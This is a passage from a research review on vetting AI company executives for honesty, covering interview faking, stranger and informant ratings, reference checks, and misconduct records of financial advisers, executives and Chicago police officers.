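Some employers tell candidates what each question measures. In four studies that Levashina and colleagues review, this raised ratings, and there was some evidence that it made the interviews more accurate. This makes sense for ordinary skills, because a candidate who knows that a question is about planning can pick their best example of it. But when a question is about honesty, knowing this also helps a dishonest candidate decide what story to invent.

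Less honest candidates are likely to embellish more, because embellishing is itself a small act of dishonesty. They don't have to limit themselves to things that really happened to them, and can claim a colleague's good deed or make one up. Kim's experiments offer some support for this. People who said they had tried harder to seem admirable also tended to cheat and lie more in paid tasks, although the relationship was statistically significant for only one of the three interview questions.

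It isn't clear how often inventing answers helps candidates. It improved interview outcomes in Levashina and Campion's research, but Swider and colleagues (2011) found that it lowered ratings in mock interviews. Van Iddekinge, Raymark and Roth (2005) asked some students to answer honestly and others to answer like job applicants. The "applicants" got higher interview ratings, though the inflation was smaller than on personality questionnaires. In the honest group, interviewers' ratings of altruism correlated .43 with the students' own. Among the "applicants", interviewers' ratings and self-ratings did not correlate significantly for any trait, perhaps because these students had distorted their answers in the interview, on the questionnaire or in both.

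Levashina and colleagues suggest, as a proposal for research, that interviewers ask candidates who could verify a story and request details such as the number of people involved. One finding in favour of this is that fewer candidates use impression management in interviews for promotion, probably because the employer can quickly check what they say.

### Judging character from written answers

Kim instead had several strangers read a candidate's written answers and rate his or her character. The idea was that people reveal things in spontaneous writing that they don't know about themselves or cannot easily control.

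In the first experiment, 195 adults in Pittsburgh imagined applying for their dream job. Each wrote about either a mistake or a difficult dilemma at work. They also had five minutes to solve number puzzles for 25 cents per correct answer. They then put their worksheets in a recycling bin and reported their own scores. The researchers used a hidden code to match each worksheet with the claimed score and count the puzzles that the person had falsely claimed to solve.

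About fifteen students then read each answer and rated the writer's moral character from 1 (extremely weak) to 5 (extremely strong). People with higher ratings cheated less, with a correlation of −.41 for the question about a mistake and −.24 for the one about a dilemma. Self-reported conscientiousness correlated only −.17 with cheating, and self-reported Honesty-Humility had almost no correlation with it.

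This result is striking because the average answer was only 76 words long. Six research assistants later did about as well as the larger groups, which would make the method cheap. But fewer than 100 people answered each question, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the dilemma question runs from about −.04 to −.42. The offence was also trivial, since it involved at most five dollars.

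In a test closer to working life, Kim surveyed 495 employed adults about counterproductive work behaviour, including theft and false expense claims. Character ratings correlated more weakly with admitted misconduct, from −.16 to −.23. Self-reported traits predicted misconduct better, but the misconduct was also self-reported.

Another study avoided this problem by asking 87 coworkers to report the misconduct. Kim concluded that strangers' ratings predicted it better than the coworkers' own ratings of character did, but the results don't support this. For the mistake and dilemma questions, neither group's ratings predicted misconduct to a statistically significant degree. For a third question, about how an employer would describe the candidate, strangers' ratings were a significant predictor only on a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect in only one direction and so reaches significance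 more easily.

The finding most relevant to vetting comes from Kim's experiment with 606 full-time employees. Kim told some of them to present themselves as well as possible and offered gift cards to those who impressed the judges most. All the employees could then earn money by deceiving another player or claiming to have solved impossible puzzles. According to the dissertation's abstract, only the judges' ratings predicted unethical behaviour among people who were trying hard to impress.

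The evidence for that claim is weak. Ratings of overall moral character did not significantly predict cheating and lying for any of the three questions. Kim then had new judges rate narrower traits and looked separately at the quarter of participants who had tried hardest to impress. In this group, ratings of conscientiousness predicted cheating and lying for the mistake question, and ratings of proneness to guilt did so for the dilemma question. Ratings for the question about the employer again did not predict this behavior.

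These comparisons involved only 42 and 50 people, again with one-tailed tests. For the mistake question, the judges' ratings just reached significance (p = .02) and the self-reports just missed it (p = .06), which is weak evidence that one was better. The method may still deserve a larger trial with real applicants, but they would have to write under supervision, because a language model can now write a convincing 76-word statement of remorse in seconds.

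### Detecting lies from speech and manner

Interviewers who meet candidates in person can also listen to their voices and watch their faces, but this helps less than many people expect. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths without special training or aids such as a polygraph. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements, so an interviewer with the same accuracy would believe about half of a candidate's lies and doubt about four in ten true answers.

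Judges detected lies better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker, which suggests that studying a candidate's face is of little use. People also looked more deceptive when they were motivated to be believed, so honest candidates who badly want the job may look deceptive. Many of the lies in these experiments had little at stake, and the judges could not check any facts. An investigator with documents should therefore do better, but the improvement would come from the documents rather than from watching the candidate.

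Counting words with software avoids some of the biases of human judges. Kim used a program that sorts words into categories, such as anger or achievement, to look for signs that the judges had missed. In the first experiment, people who used more angry words when describing a mistake cheated more. The correlation was .43, but it was only .01 in the employee survey and .14 in the gift card experiment. Words like "she" and "they" were even less reliable. Judges tended to give higher ratings to people who used more of these words when describing a dilemma, but those people admitted to more misconduct in the employee survey and cheated and lied less in the gift card experiment.

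In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (2012), David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina studied people much more like the heads of AI companies. They analysed transcripts of nearly 30,000 calls in which chief executives and chief financial officers discussed company results with investors. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to its accounts for that period. On deceptive calls, executives referred more often to what everybody supposedly knows and less often to shareholder value. Chief executives also used extremely positive words more often and anxious words less often.

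Larcker and Zakolyukina tested their models on calls they had not used to build them. The models did 6% to 16% better than random guessing, at least as well as models based on financial and accounting figures. That accuracy could justify a closer look at a company's accounts, but it is far too low to justify rejecting a candidate. Executives who know which words look suspicious can also avoid them.

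The labels are also imperfect. An executive whose speech was labeled deceptive may have repeated false figures in good faith, and speech by executives whose frauds went undetected was labeled honest.

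## Studies of references and reports by people who know the candidate

An interviewer spends an hour or two with a candidate, while a former colleague may have watched the same person deal with bad news for years. Employers usually draw on this knowledge through reference checks, in which they question people the candidate has worked with. Psychologists collect informant ratings, in which people judge the character or conduct of someone they know. Informant ratings predict job performance better than self-ratings do. But researchers have seldom tested whether they predict serious misconduct, and the people around a powerful executive have unusual reasons to keep quiet.

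### Ordinary reference checks

The standard estimate of the validity of reference checks is .26, from a review by Hunter and Hunter (1984) that QIC-WD's *Reference Checks* (2020) still relied on. The estimate is for predicting job performance, not honesty. In the earlier example of 200 people, a validity of .26 would mean 13 more correct classifications per hundred than chance.

One likely reason for the low figure is that candidates usually choose their own referees. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*, a study of burnout and well-being at work, also let participants choose the colleagues who rated them, and compared the results to letters of recommendation. It cites earlier work in which people gave better ratings on all of the Big Five traits to those they liked.

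Referees who know something bad may also refuse to share it. In the 1970s and 1980s, some Americans sued former employers over references, mostly for defamation or breach of privacy. Organisations reacted by refusing to give references or confirming only that the person had worked there. Many states have since passed laws to protect honest references, but QIC-WD says fuller ones have been slow to return. According to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Reference Checking in Federal Hiring* (2005), many referees misunderstand their legal risk, and getting them to discuss sensitive topics sometimes takes skilful questioning.

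The Board, a federal agency that oversees civil service employment, notes that employees who settle a dispute with their agency may get a "clean record" in the settlement, which makes later reference checks less reliable. An AI executive with good lawyers could presumably negotiate something similar. The Board also describes employers who skip the check because they have become attached to a candidate and don't want to hear anything that would change their minds. A company that has spent months trying to recruit a famous researcher could easily make that mistake.

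### Structured references and dismissal

*Reference Checking*, a guide from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), recommends structuring reference checks like interviews. A structured call takes about 20 minutes, and OPM advises making at least three. OPM cites Taylor, Pajo and colleagues (2004), who examined the validity of a structured telephone check. According to OPM, references alone predict performance less well than cognitive tests, but they can improve predictions when added to cognitive tests and self-report personality questionnaires.

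Hedricks, Robie and Oswald (2013), in *Web‐based Multisource Reference Checking*, studied online reference checks in which several referees assess each candidate. In data from real job candidates, they found acceptable agreement between referees. The references predicted which employees would leave involuntarily, but not which would resign. This is roughly what one would hope for, because people resign for many reasons that a former colleague cannot foresee.

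However, dismissal is only a rough sign of misconduct. Employers also dismiss people for poor work, and someone who resigns before an investigation ends is recorded as leaving voluntarily. A board controlled by a founder might never dismiss that founder, even for misconduct.

SkillSurvey, which sells online reference checks, also has a commercial interest in the result. SHRM, the professional society for human resources staff, describes Hedricks in a speaker profile (*Cynthia Hedricks*) as the company's chief analytics officer. Robie worked at a university, but he later co-wrote a conference paper with three SkillSurvey staff (SkillSurvey, 2018). None of this shows that the result is wrong, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence than another study from the vendor.

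### Why acquaintances predict performance better than self-ratings

Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled 263 samples in which other people rated the personalities of 44,178 individuals. A few of these samples included measures of job performance. The table compares the corrected validity of one other person's rating, usually a colleague's, with that of self-ratings from an earlier meta-analysis.

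| Trait | Self-rating | One other person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .20 | .29 |
| Openness | .04 | .22 |
| Agreeableness | .11 | .17 |
| Emotional stability | .11 | .17 |
| Extraversion | .11 | .11 |

The right-hand column is based on only six or seven samples and fewer than 1,200 people. But the gap for conscientiousness is larger than the margin of error, and the statistical corrections, if anything, favored the self-ratings. Adding a candidate's own rating of conscientiousness to a colleague's raises the validity only from .29 to .31.

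Connelly and Ones doubt that self-flattery on questionnaires fully explains why other people's ratings predict job performance better than self-ratings, because others' ratings were no better at predicting the first impressions people made on strangers. The advantage may not depend on seeing how someone behaves at work either. In a study of 97 people by Hülsheger and Connelly (2010), friends' ratings predicted job performance about as well as colleagues' ratings usually do, and considerably better than self-ratings. Acquaintances may predict better because they mainly report a person's reputation, which comes from what that person has done in front of others, while self-ratings also reflect private motives and self-image.

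Closeness seems to matter more than hours spent together. For emotional stability, the corrected correlation between people's self-ratings and others' ratings of them was .54 for relatives, .42 for friends, .18 for work colleagues and .10 for strangers. A colleague who has worked closely with a chief executive for years may therefore know little about what worries her.

But these figures measure agreement with self-ratings, and a spouse may share a person's illusions about themselves. Connelly and Ones called for studies that directly compare how well close friends and colleagues predict behaviour. They also found that closeness helped only slightly with traits that attract strong approval or disapproval, such as agreeableness, perhaps because raters' judgements depend on how much they like the person. Honesty is probably another such trait.

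A single informant is also unreliable. Two acquaintances' ratings of the same person generally correlate between .30 and .45, so researchers need to average ratings from five to ten people to reach a reliability of .80. Based on the figures for conscientiousness, validity would rise from .29 with one rater to about .40 with three and .49 with ten. This assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

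### What acquaintances notice about misconduct

All of those validities are for job performance. Informants might be even more useful for detecting bad character, because some people hide it or fail to see it in themselves. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits*, a study of prisoners, suggests that informants may be particularly helpful for assessing traits that conflict with a person's ideal self-image, such as manipulativeness.

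Research on reports of misconduct itself is less encouraging. Colleagues and supervisors report less misconduct than employees admit to. Berry, Carpenter and Barratt (2012) pooled studies that had collected both kinds of report and found that those from other people added little information to the employees' own. But the employees were answering researchers' questions and had no job at stake, so this does not mean an AI company should question candidates rather than their colleagues.

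For a doctoral dissertation at the University of Minnesota, *Cross-context Examinations of the Big Five Aspect Scales Predicting Counterproductive Behavior*, Ellis (2021) asked acquaintances of college students about the students' misconduct. Closer acquaintances agreed slightly better with what the students said about themselves, but they also tended to report less misconduct against other people. They may have been protecting their friends, or the students may have treated their friends better than everyone else. Ellis also notes that misconduct against people is often easier for others to see than misconduct against an organisation. A colleague giving a reference may therefore know that an engineer has a temper but not that he has copied model weights.

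### Strangers' ratings of US legislators

The same dissertation contains a rare attempt to link personality ratings to misconduct by people in power. Ellis sampled 160 members of Congress who had been in office between 2010 and 2016. For each, she prepared two five-minute videos, one of a speech in Congress and one of an interview, and removed names, parties and contentious topics. Each of 983 students and paid online workers watched one video and rated the speaker's personality, which produced usable ratings of 153 legislators. The great majority of raters did not know who the speaker was.

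Ellis and her assistants then searched news reports and congressional records for misconduct between January 2010 and January 2019. Their categories included lying, misuse of power, discrimination and condoning other people's wrongdoing. About a third of the legislators had engaged in organisational misconduct, and about a third in interpersonal misconduct.

The personality ratings predicted little of this misconduct. Legislators who seemed industrious in interviews had slightly less misconduct on record (a corrected correlation of −.19), but those who seemed industrious in speeches had slightly more (.24), and neither estimate was precise. The most successful model combined ratings from speeches with gender, party and years in office. It explained 10% of the variance in interpersonal misconduct, equivalent to a validity of about .32. The other models that predicted anything each explained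 between 1% and 6% of the variance in some type of misconduct.

One result does look relevant to honesty. When Ellis combined the ratings from both videos, legislators rated as more agreeable had fewer recorded cases of lying and breaking agreements, with a correlation of −.30. But she tested many traits against many kinds of misconduct, so a few correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

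The study is a weak test of informant ratings because none of the raters knew the legislators personally. Ellis acknowledges that friends or coworkers might have judged them more accurately. She could count only misconduct that had become public. Her count began six years before the study, so some of the misconduct may have happened before the speeches and interviews that the raters watched.

Still, the findings give reason for caution about judging AI executives by their podcast appearances. Raters could barely distinguish one legislator from another on conscientiousness, with a reliability of .38 for interviews and .30 for speeches. Ellis suggests that people who reach such positions vary less in personality than the general public. They may also have learned to look diligent on camera.

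Better-informed raters might be more accurate. Ellis cites a 2004 study by Ones in which more conscientious US presidents behaved more ethically in office. But ratings of politicians at that level often come from biographers and historians, who already know how the presidency turned out.

### Informants around a powerful person

Most of the people rated in this research had little power over their raters, but the head of an AI company has a great deal. A researcher who criticises one chief executive may worry that the few others in the field won't hire them. Former employees may still own shares that would lose value if damaging facts became public. Investors and suppliers have similar reasons to give favourable reports.

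Rivals have an incentive to criticize the candidate. A co-founder who left after a quarrel and now runs a competing company might exaggerate, but might also know the most about what happened. Ignoring everyone with a grudge would exclude many people a dishonest executive has harmed.

People who give references can also coordinate their praise without lying. Loyal deputies may compare notes before an assessor calls, or the executive may remind them of stories that show him at his best. Ten references would then contain little more information than one. In the calculation for conscientiousness, ten independent raters had a validity of .49. If half of each rater's error came from a source all ten shared, such as fear of the same boss, the validity would be only about .35. Three such raters would have a validity of .33, which is almost as high.

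An assessor could instead approach former subordinates the candidate did not choose and promise them confidentiality. Subordinates see how an executive treats people who depend on him, and those who have left have less to fear from him. There is almost no direct evidence on how accurate their reports are. Of the 263 samples that Connelly and Ones collected, one used ratings by subordinates and two used ratings by people the person being rated had listed as references.

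A hypothetical case shows why the choice of informants matters. Suppose 30 people once reported to an executive, and six of them saw him deceive his board. If he names three referees, he will avoid those six. If the assessor instead picks ten of the 30 at random, the chance of including at least one witness is 93%. But if each witness has only a one-third chance of being willing to talk, the chance of hearing about the deception is 51%. If confidentiality raises each witness's chance of talking to two thirds, the chance of hearing about it rises to 80%.

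Confidentiality also makes it safer to lie. Suppose that one in twenty former subordinates would invent an accusation against an honest executive. Ten confidential reports would then include at least one false accusation 40% of the time. If the assessor acted only on two or more accusations, the chance of acting against the honest executive would fall to 9%. But the chance of hearing from two genuine witnesses against the dishonest executive would be only about 40%.

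Named referees are easier to hold to account. The assessor can consider their motives, and the candidate can reply to what they say. A candidate who doesn't know the source of an accusation may be unable to rebut it, but giving the details may reveal the source, especially if few people witnessed the alleged conduct. Confidential reports are also hard to obtain. The law can require references in banking, but elsewhere a former employer may refuse to help an assessor find the right people to ask.

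People close to a powerful founder do sometimes speak up, as colleagues did about the leaders of OpenAI and the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Merit Systems Protection Board recommends that references be based on observed work and that the questioner press for specifics. If an informant accuses the candidate of dishonesty, the assessor should ask for dates, documents and the names of others who were present, in order to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the informant's word.

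## Records of past conduct and later misconduct

An assessor can read court and regulatory records even if nobody is willing to talk, and a conviction or disciplinary finding is harder to fake than an interview answer. Researchers have compared such records with other misconduct among financial advisers, company executives and police officers. In each group, people with a bad record accounted for more than their share of the misconduct, but most of the advisers and executives involved in misconduct had clean records beforehand.

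### Financial advisers

American financial advisers have to report customer complaints, regulatory findings, criminal cases and some dismissals to a public database called BrokerCheck. It is run by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used it to follow about 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015. Not every entry is a sign of wrongdoing, so they counted only six of the 23 categories as misconduct, including criminal convictions, penalties from regulators and customer disputes that ended in a payment to the customer. About 0.6% of advisers received a new misconduct entry in an average year, and about 7% had received at least one during their careers.

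Of the advisers with one offence, 27% had a second, compared with the roughly 2% expected if misconduct were purely a matter of chance. Some firms attract more complaints because of what they sell or who their customers are, so Egan and colleagues also compared advisers in the same firm, county and year. Those with a record were 2.4 percentage points more likely to offend in a given year than colleagues without one. The average adviser has a 0.6% chance of offending in a given year, so past offenders are about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

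That is a large difference, but it is little help in predicting what any one adviser will do. In a given year, about 97% of the advisers with a record do nothing that leads to a new entry. The figures imply a correlation of only about .08 between having a record and offending in a particular year, partly because few advisers offend in any one year. They also imply that roughly two thirds of new misconduct comes from advisers with clean records, so an employer who refused to hire anyone with a record would avoid only about a third of it.

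Many firms hire advisers with records of misconduct. In the year after an offence, 48% of advisers left their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. Of the offenders who left, 44% found another job in the industry within a year, not far below the 52% of other leavers. They tended to join firms that already employed more people with records and were less likely to dismiss anyone for a new offence. The records were public, so these firms could easily have checked them before hiring.

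Some advisers who seemed to leave the industry had only changed regulators. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, combined FINRA's data with the registers of investment advisers and insurance sellers. In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules to push out brokers with bad records, and thousands of high-risk brokers gave up their FINRA registration. But 98% of the targeted brokers who left are registered to sell insurance, and most can still sell investment products. Brokers with a record of misconduct under FINRA continued to have more misconduct in insurance. FINRA barred one broker in 2008 after alleging that he had sent clients false account statements to hide their losses. In 2022 he still held five kinds of insurance licence in Florida.

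Records can also help predict fraud by whole firms. US investment managers must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, about past violations, conflicts of interest and how the managers are monitored. *Predicting fraud by investment managers* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2012) used these disclosures to estimate each firm's risk of fraud. The 5% of firms with the highest estimated risk accounted for 29% of the fraud cases and over 40% of the money lost. Fraud is rare enough that nearly all of these firms would be honest, so flagging them would give a false positive rate of about 5% too.

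For a check that costs almost nothing, this is a good result. But 71% of the frauds were at firms that the model ranked as safer, and past violations were only some of its inputs. In a follow-up, Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) found that fraud by rogue employees was more predictable than firm-wide fraud, though they could predict both to some extent. Deception led by the head of an AI company would be more like firm-wide fraud.

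Offences from before someone's career seem to be a weaker signal. *Financial Gatekeepers and Investor Protection* (Law and Mills, 2019) compares advisers with and without a criminal record from before they entered the profession. Law's summary of an earlier version, *Do Financial Gatekeepers Under-Protect Investors?*, reports that 2.3% of advisers had such a record. These advisers were 32% more likely than the others to receive customer complaints, and complaints against them were 63% more likely to lead to settlements above $100,000.

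A 32% increase is much smaller than a fivefold one, although the two studies measured different outcomes. One reason may be that drug possession at nineteen has little to do with cheating a client at forty. FINRA panels have admitted people on the grounds that their offences were "youthful indiscretions". Another likely reason is that employers and regulators had already turned away the applicants who worried them most. The people with criminal records who remained in the data were those someone had judged safe, which would make a record look less informative than it is.

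### Executives

White-collar criminals often have earlier arrests. In the studies that Law and Mills cite, between 39% and 78% of offenders had some kind of record. In one of these studies, 43% of 1,090 offenders had been arrested before. Among those who had held executive positions or owned significant assets, 28% had been arrested before and 10% had a previous felony conviction. A check for earlier arrests would therefore have missed 72% of this group, the offenders who most resemble the heads of AI companies.

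These figures have no comparison group of honest executives. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2012) provided one in *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*. They matched each of 109 companies that the SEC had pursued for accounting fraud with a company in the same broad industry that had a similar estimated risk of fraud but no case against it. Private investigators then searched public databases for the executives' offences before the fraud began, from speeding tickets to domestic violence.

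In the fraud group, 20% of chief executives had a record, compared with 4.5% in the comparison group. Twelve chief executives in the fraud group, and none in the comparison group, had records of more serious offences such as drink-driving or drug felonies. Chief executives with a record were also several times more likely to be named as perpetrators by the SEC. However, only about 27 of the 218 chief executives had any record, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

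Davidson and colleagues then compared the chief executive with the chief financial officer at 75 of the fraudulent companies. The SEC had named one, both or neither as perpetrators. An executive with a record was 42% more likely to be named. This is stronger evidence about individuals, because the two executives shared a company, auditors and board. According to *Do Personal Ethics Influence Corporate Ethics?* (2016), an early draft of a study on marital infidelity, Mironov found a similar pattern among Russian firms, with more money going missing from those whose managers had more traffic violations. The draft also cites work by Benmelech and Frydman, who found that chief executives with military experience were less likely to be involved in fraud.

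Even so, 80% of the chief executives in the fraud group had a clean record. A record also looks more informative in this sample than it would be in practice, because half of the companies sampled were fraudulent. If one company in fifty were committing fraud, about 8% of chief executives with a record would be running a fraudulent company, compared with just under 2% of those without. A record such as a speeding ticket might therefore justify a closer look at the company's accounts, but it would be a poor reason to reject someone.

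The same investigators looked for signs of lavish spending: cars that cost over $75,000, boats longer than 25 feet, and homes worth more than twice the local average. Chief executives who owned such things were no more likely than others to be named in a fraud. But their companies had more fraud by other insiders and more accidental accounting errors. Davidson and colleagues think frugal executives run tighter controls. If so, owning an expensive car indicates how closely a chief executive supervises others, not whether he lies. The measure would also flag many honest people, since 53 of the 109 chief executives in the comparison group owned luxury goods.

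Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, studied a more private kind of record. In 2015, hackers published the customer data of Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. The researchers matched its payment records to the names and addresses of people in several professions. The table shows how many had paid to use the site.

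| Group | People accused or found guilty of misconduct | Matched comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Defendants in SEC cases, compared with advisers | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Defendants in SEC cases, compared with executives | 4.0% | 1.8% |

The gap is similar in every row, though in the third row it is not quite statistically significant. Companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer had paid to use the site were more than twice as likely to misstate their accounts or face a class action lawsuit from shareholders. In the 2016 draft, use of the site by other top executives had no such relationship with corporate misconduct. If a dishonest company culture explained both the affairs and the misconduct, one would expect use by those executives to be related to misconduct too.

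This record is close to useless for judging individuals, though. About 97% of the police officers with misconduct had never paid to use the site, and the correlation between payment and misconduct in the police sample works out to about .06. Of 5,451 chief executives and chief financial officers, 95 were paying users. The police complaints date from 2010 to 2018 and the payments from 2008 to 2015, so some officers may have joined the site after the complaints. The data are also available only because they were stolen, and an employer could hardly search stolen records of people's affairs routinely.

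Narcissism is worth measuring because it predicted misconduct well in questionnaire studies, but executives seldom take personality tests for researchers. Some researchers instead infer it from public material, such as the size of a chief executive's signature or of his photograph in the annual report, on the theory that people with a high opinion of themselves take up more space. The size of a signature also depends on handwriting habits and the space on the form, and anyone who knows about the measure can deliberately sign smaller.

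Davidson and colleagues also compared narcissism and found no significant difference between the chief executives of fraudulent companies and those of other companies. With only 218 companies, they could easily have missed a weak relationship. The fraud group did score higher on overconfidence. An earlier study they cite, by Schrand and Zechman, may explain why. Overconfident chief executives were more likely to begin with small overstatements that accounting rules allow, which could lead to fraud when the profits they hoped for didn't come.

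Dey (2022), who worked on the study of legal records, has since advised boards to pay attention to what executives do off the job. Boards can reasonably use what they find to decide where to strengthen controls, but the evidence does not support treating traffic tickets or large houses as a test of character. Executives' professional records may be more useful to boards. Egan and colleagues found that at advisory firms where an owner or executive had a misconduct record, the rate of new misconduct among advisers was about 37% higher than average. They warn that such executives may contribute to misconduct, but firms that tolerate misconduct may also attract such executives.

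### Complaints against police officers

Like people who run an AI company, police officers hold power over people who cannot easily resist it, and their colleagues may be reluctant to report them. Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach studied civilian allegations against Chicago officers from 2002 to 2014 and the lawsuits that the city paid to settle. *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's summary of the research, reports that the 5% of officers with the worst allegation records were much more likely to face lawsuits, complaints from supervisors and allegations of off-duty misconduct. The relationship was especially strong for the worst 1%, who generated almost five times the usual number of payouts, according to the American Economic Association.

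Officers below roughly the 80th or 90th percentile for complaints differed little in later misconduct from officers with no allegations. A single complaint may come from an unlucky arrest or an angry suspect, and only a long series is hard to explain that way.

Removing the worst officers would also have had only a small effect. If Chicago had taken the worst 1%, about 120 people, out of regular contact with civilians and replaced them with average officers, it would have saved just over $6 million in payouts between 2009 and 2014. That is about 2% of what the city paid in misconduct cases over that period, which was nearly $50 million a year. The cutoff would probably have missed Jason Van Dyke, the officer charged with murdering the teenager Laquan McDonald. More than 20 civilians had made allegations against him since 2000, which placed him in the worst 3%.

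In *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, Chalfin and Kaplan (2020) simulated a more drastic policy, also with Chicago data. They ranked officers by predicted risk, removed the riskiest 10% and replaced them with officers from the middle of the ranking. According to Freethink's *It's not enough to remove "bad apples" from police forces*, doing this at the end of the officers' probation would reduce use-of-force complaints by only 6% over the next ten years. Ranking officers by complaints from their first five years would raise the reduction to 16%.

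The two projects' findings are compatible. A few officers are much worse than the rest, but most complaints concern other officers, and the worst are hard to identify early. Waiting five years gives a better ranking but allows five years of harm. The results also depend on how well complaints measure misconduct. An officer who makes many arrests in a violent district will attract more complaints than an equally rough colleague with a desk job.

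Thousands of officers may contribute to the harm a police force does, whereas a single executive might be responsible for most of the harm an AI company does. Removing the worst person could therefore achieve far more at an AI company than in the Chicago police, if someone can identify that person. But the Chicago data are most informative about officers with many complaints from strangers who have no connection to one another. An executive is unlikely to accumulate a similar record, because the people with grounds for complaint are mostly colleagues who know one another and depend on the executive.

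### Clean records, investigations and old offences

A clean record makes it less likely that someone is dishonest, but often not by much. In the earlier example of 900 executives, 60 of the 870 with clean records had committed fraud without getting caught, so a clean record lowers the estimated chance of past fraud from 10% to about 7%.

A clean record can reflect a lack of opportunity as well as a failure of detection. Egan and colleagues note that some registered advisers never deal with customers and so have little chance to cheat them. At one large firm, 19% of all advisers had a misconduct record, but the share may have been 25% to 28% among those with customers. Similarly, AI researchers who have not yet held power have had little chance to abuse it.

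Records also depend on whom the authorities choose to investigate. In Davidson and colleagues' data, fraud correlated at .15 with press coverage of the company and at .09 with the chief executive's legal record. Journalists may have been drawn to companies with something to hide, or regulators may have looked harder at companies in the news. After adjusting for press coverage, the researchers still found that executives with a record were more likely to commit fraud, but they acknowledge that they could study only fraud that the SEC had detected and pursued. A famous founder attracts more scrutiny than an obscure deputy, so a longer list of allegations does not necessarily mean worse conduct.

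Offences become much less predictive as they age. Among financial advisers, the chance of another misconduct entry was 11% one year after an offence, about 4% after five years and 1.5% after nine, which is still two and a half times the average. Related complaints about the same episode, recorded in different years, may account for part of the early peak. Some of the decline may also have occurred because the worst offenders left, in which case those who remain have not necessarily reformed. In a summary of their research, Law and Mills argue that even a criminal record from many years before someone became an adviser is a meaningful warning sign. The adviser data are consistent with this if "meaningful" doesn't mean strong.

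An assessor has to ask how recent and serious an offence was, and how similar it was to the conduct that causes concern. Past professional misconduct seems to predict later professional misconduct better than an early criminal record does, so evidence that an executive misled a previous board should count for much more than a drink-driving conviction from college.

### What would count as a record for an AI executive

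Financial advisers have a public register with standard categories. An assessor of an AI executive would have to compile a file from court documents, regulators' findings, board minutes and the executive's public statements. Much of the most useful material would be confidential, and a board that wants an executive to leave quietly may write nothing down.

An assessor could also use public commitments, which anyone can read. AI companies and their leaders make promises about testing, safety spending, access for outside researchers and the conditions under which they would stop. The assessor could list the promises an executive made before a certain date and check which ones he kept. This works for specific promises, such as giving outside testers two weeks with every new model, but many promises, such as taking safety seriously, are too vague to break.

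Even a clearly broken promise needs interpretation, because the executive may have lacked the authority to keep it or the board may have overruled him. Scoring executives by the percentage of promises they kept would also count an openly announced change of policy, such as Anthropic's on pausing development, the same as a promise that someone quietly abandoned and then denied abandoning. An executive who promised only what he was going to do anyway would score highest. If such scores affected appointments, executives would soon promise less.

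None of the studies of advisers, executives or police officers tests whether breaking public commitments predicts later misconduct. The closest evidence concerns marital infidelity, which Griffin and colleagues studied partly because it involves trust and keeping commitments. Their results suggest a modest connection between deceiving a spouse and professional misconduct. But unlike a marriage vow, which is a personal promise to one person, a corporate pledge is often written by a committee and may depend on what competitors do.

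Researchers could test the idea on chief executives of listed companies instead of waiting until there are enough AI executives to study. These chief executives regularly promise to keep factories open after a takeover, to cut emissions by a certain year or to limit their own pay. Researchers could record several thousand of these promises, and reviewers who don't know what later happened to the companies could judge which ones the executives broke without admitting it. The researchers could then compare these judgments with later frauds and false statements to investors. To separate the executive's effect from the company's, they could follow executives who moved to a new employer, or compare two executives of the same company as Davidson and colleagues did.

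Until someone does this, an assessor cannot quantify how much a broken public promise should count against a candidate. A documented lie to a board or a regulator is different, because it is already the kind of conduct that vetting is meant to prevent. The assessor can ask the candidate to explain the lie and check the explanation against the documents.

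## Experiments on stable honesty and on the effects of power

All vetting treats conduct in one setting as evidence about conduct in another. An assessor who clears a research director to become chief executive assumes that someone who was honest with a small team will be honest with a board, and that the extra power won't change this. Assessors can't test either assumption cleanly with records and references, because people choose their jobs and employers choose whom to promote. Experimenters can avoid this problem by putting the same people in several situations or assigning power at random. They have found that honesty carries over modestly between settings, and that people with more power over others' money tend to take more of it.

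### Character and situation

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal when the children thought nobody would know. In one test, children marked their own papers after the researchers had secretly copied the answers. Other tests used party games, athletic contests and coins that a child could pocket. Their *Studies in Deceit* (1928) reported that children who cheated in one setting were often honest in another. The average correlation between two tests was about .23.

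Most people expect much more consistency. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) describes a study that asked people how often the more honest of two individuals in one situation would also be the more honest in the next. They typically guessed about 80% of the time, which implies a correlation of .81. With a correlation of .23, the true figure is below 60%.

Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, used findings like these to argue that most people have no character in the traditional sense. People with broad traits such as honesty or compassion would show those traits in very different situations. Experiments suggest that most people don't, so they probably lack such traits. Most of the evidence was about helping. In one experiment, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with one of 25 who had found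 nothing. In another, 70% of people who were alone tried to help a woman who seemed to be hurt in the next room, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored her cries.

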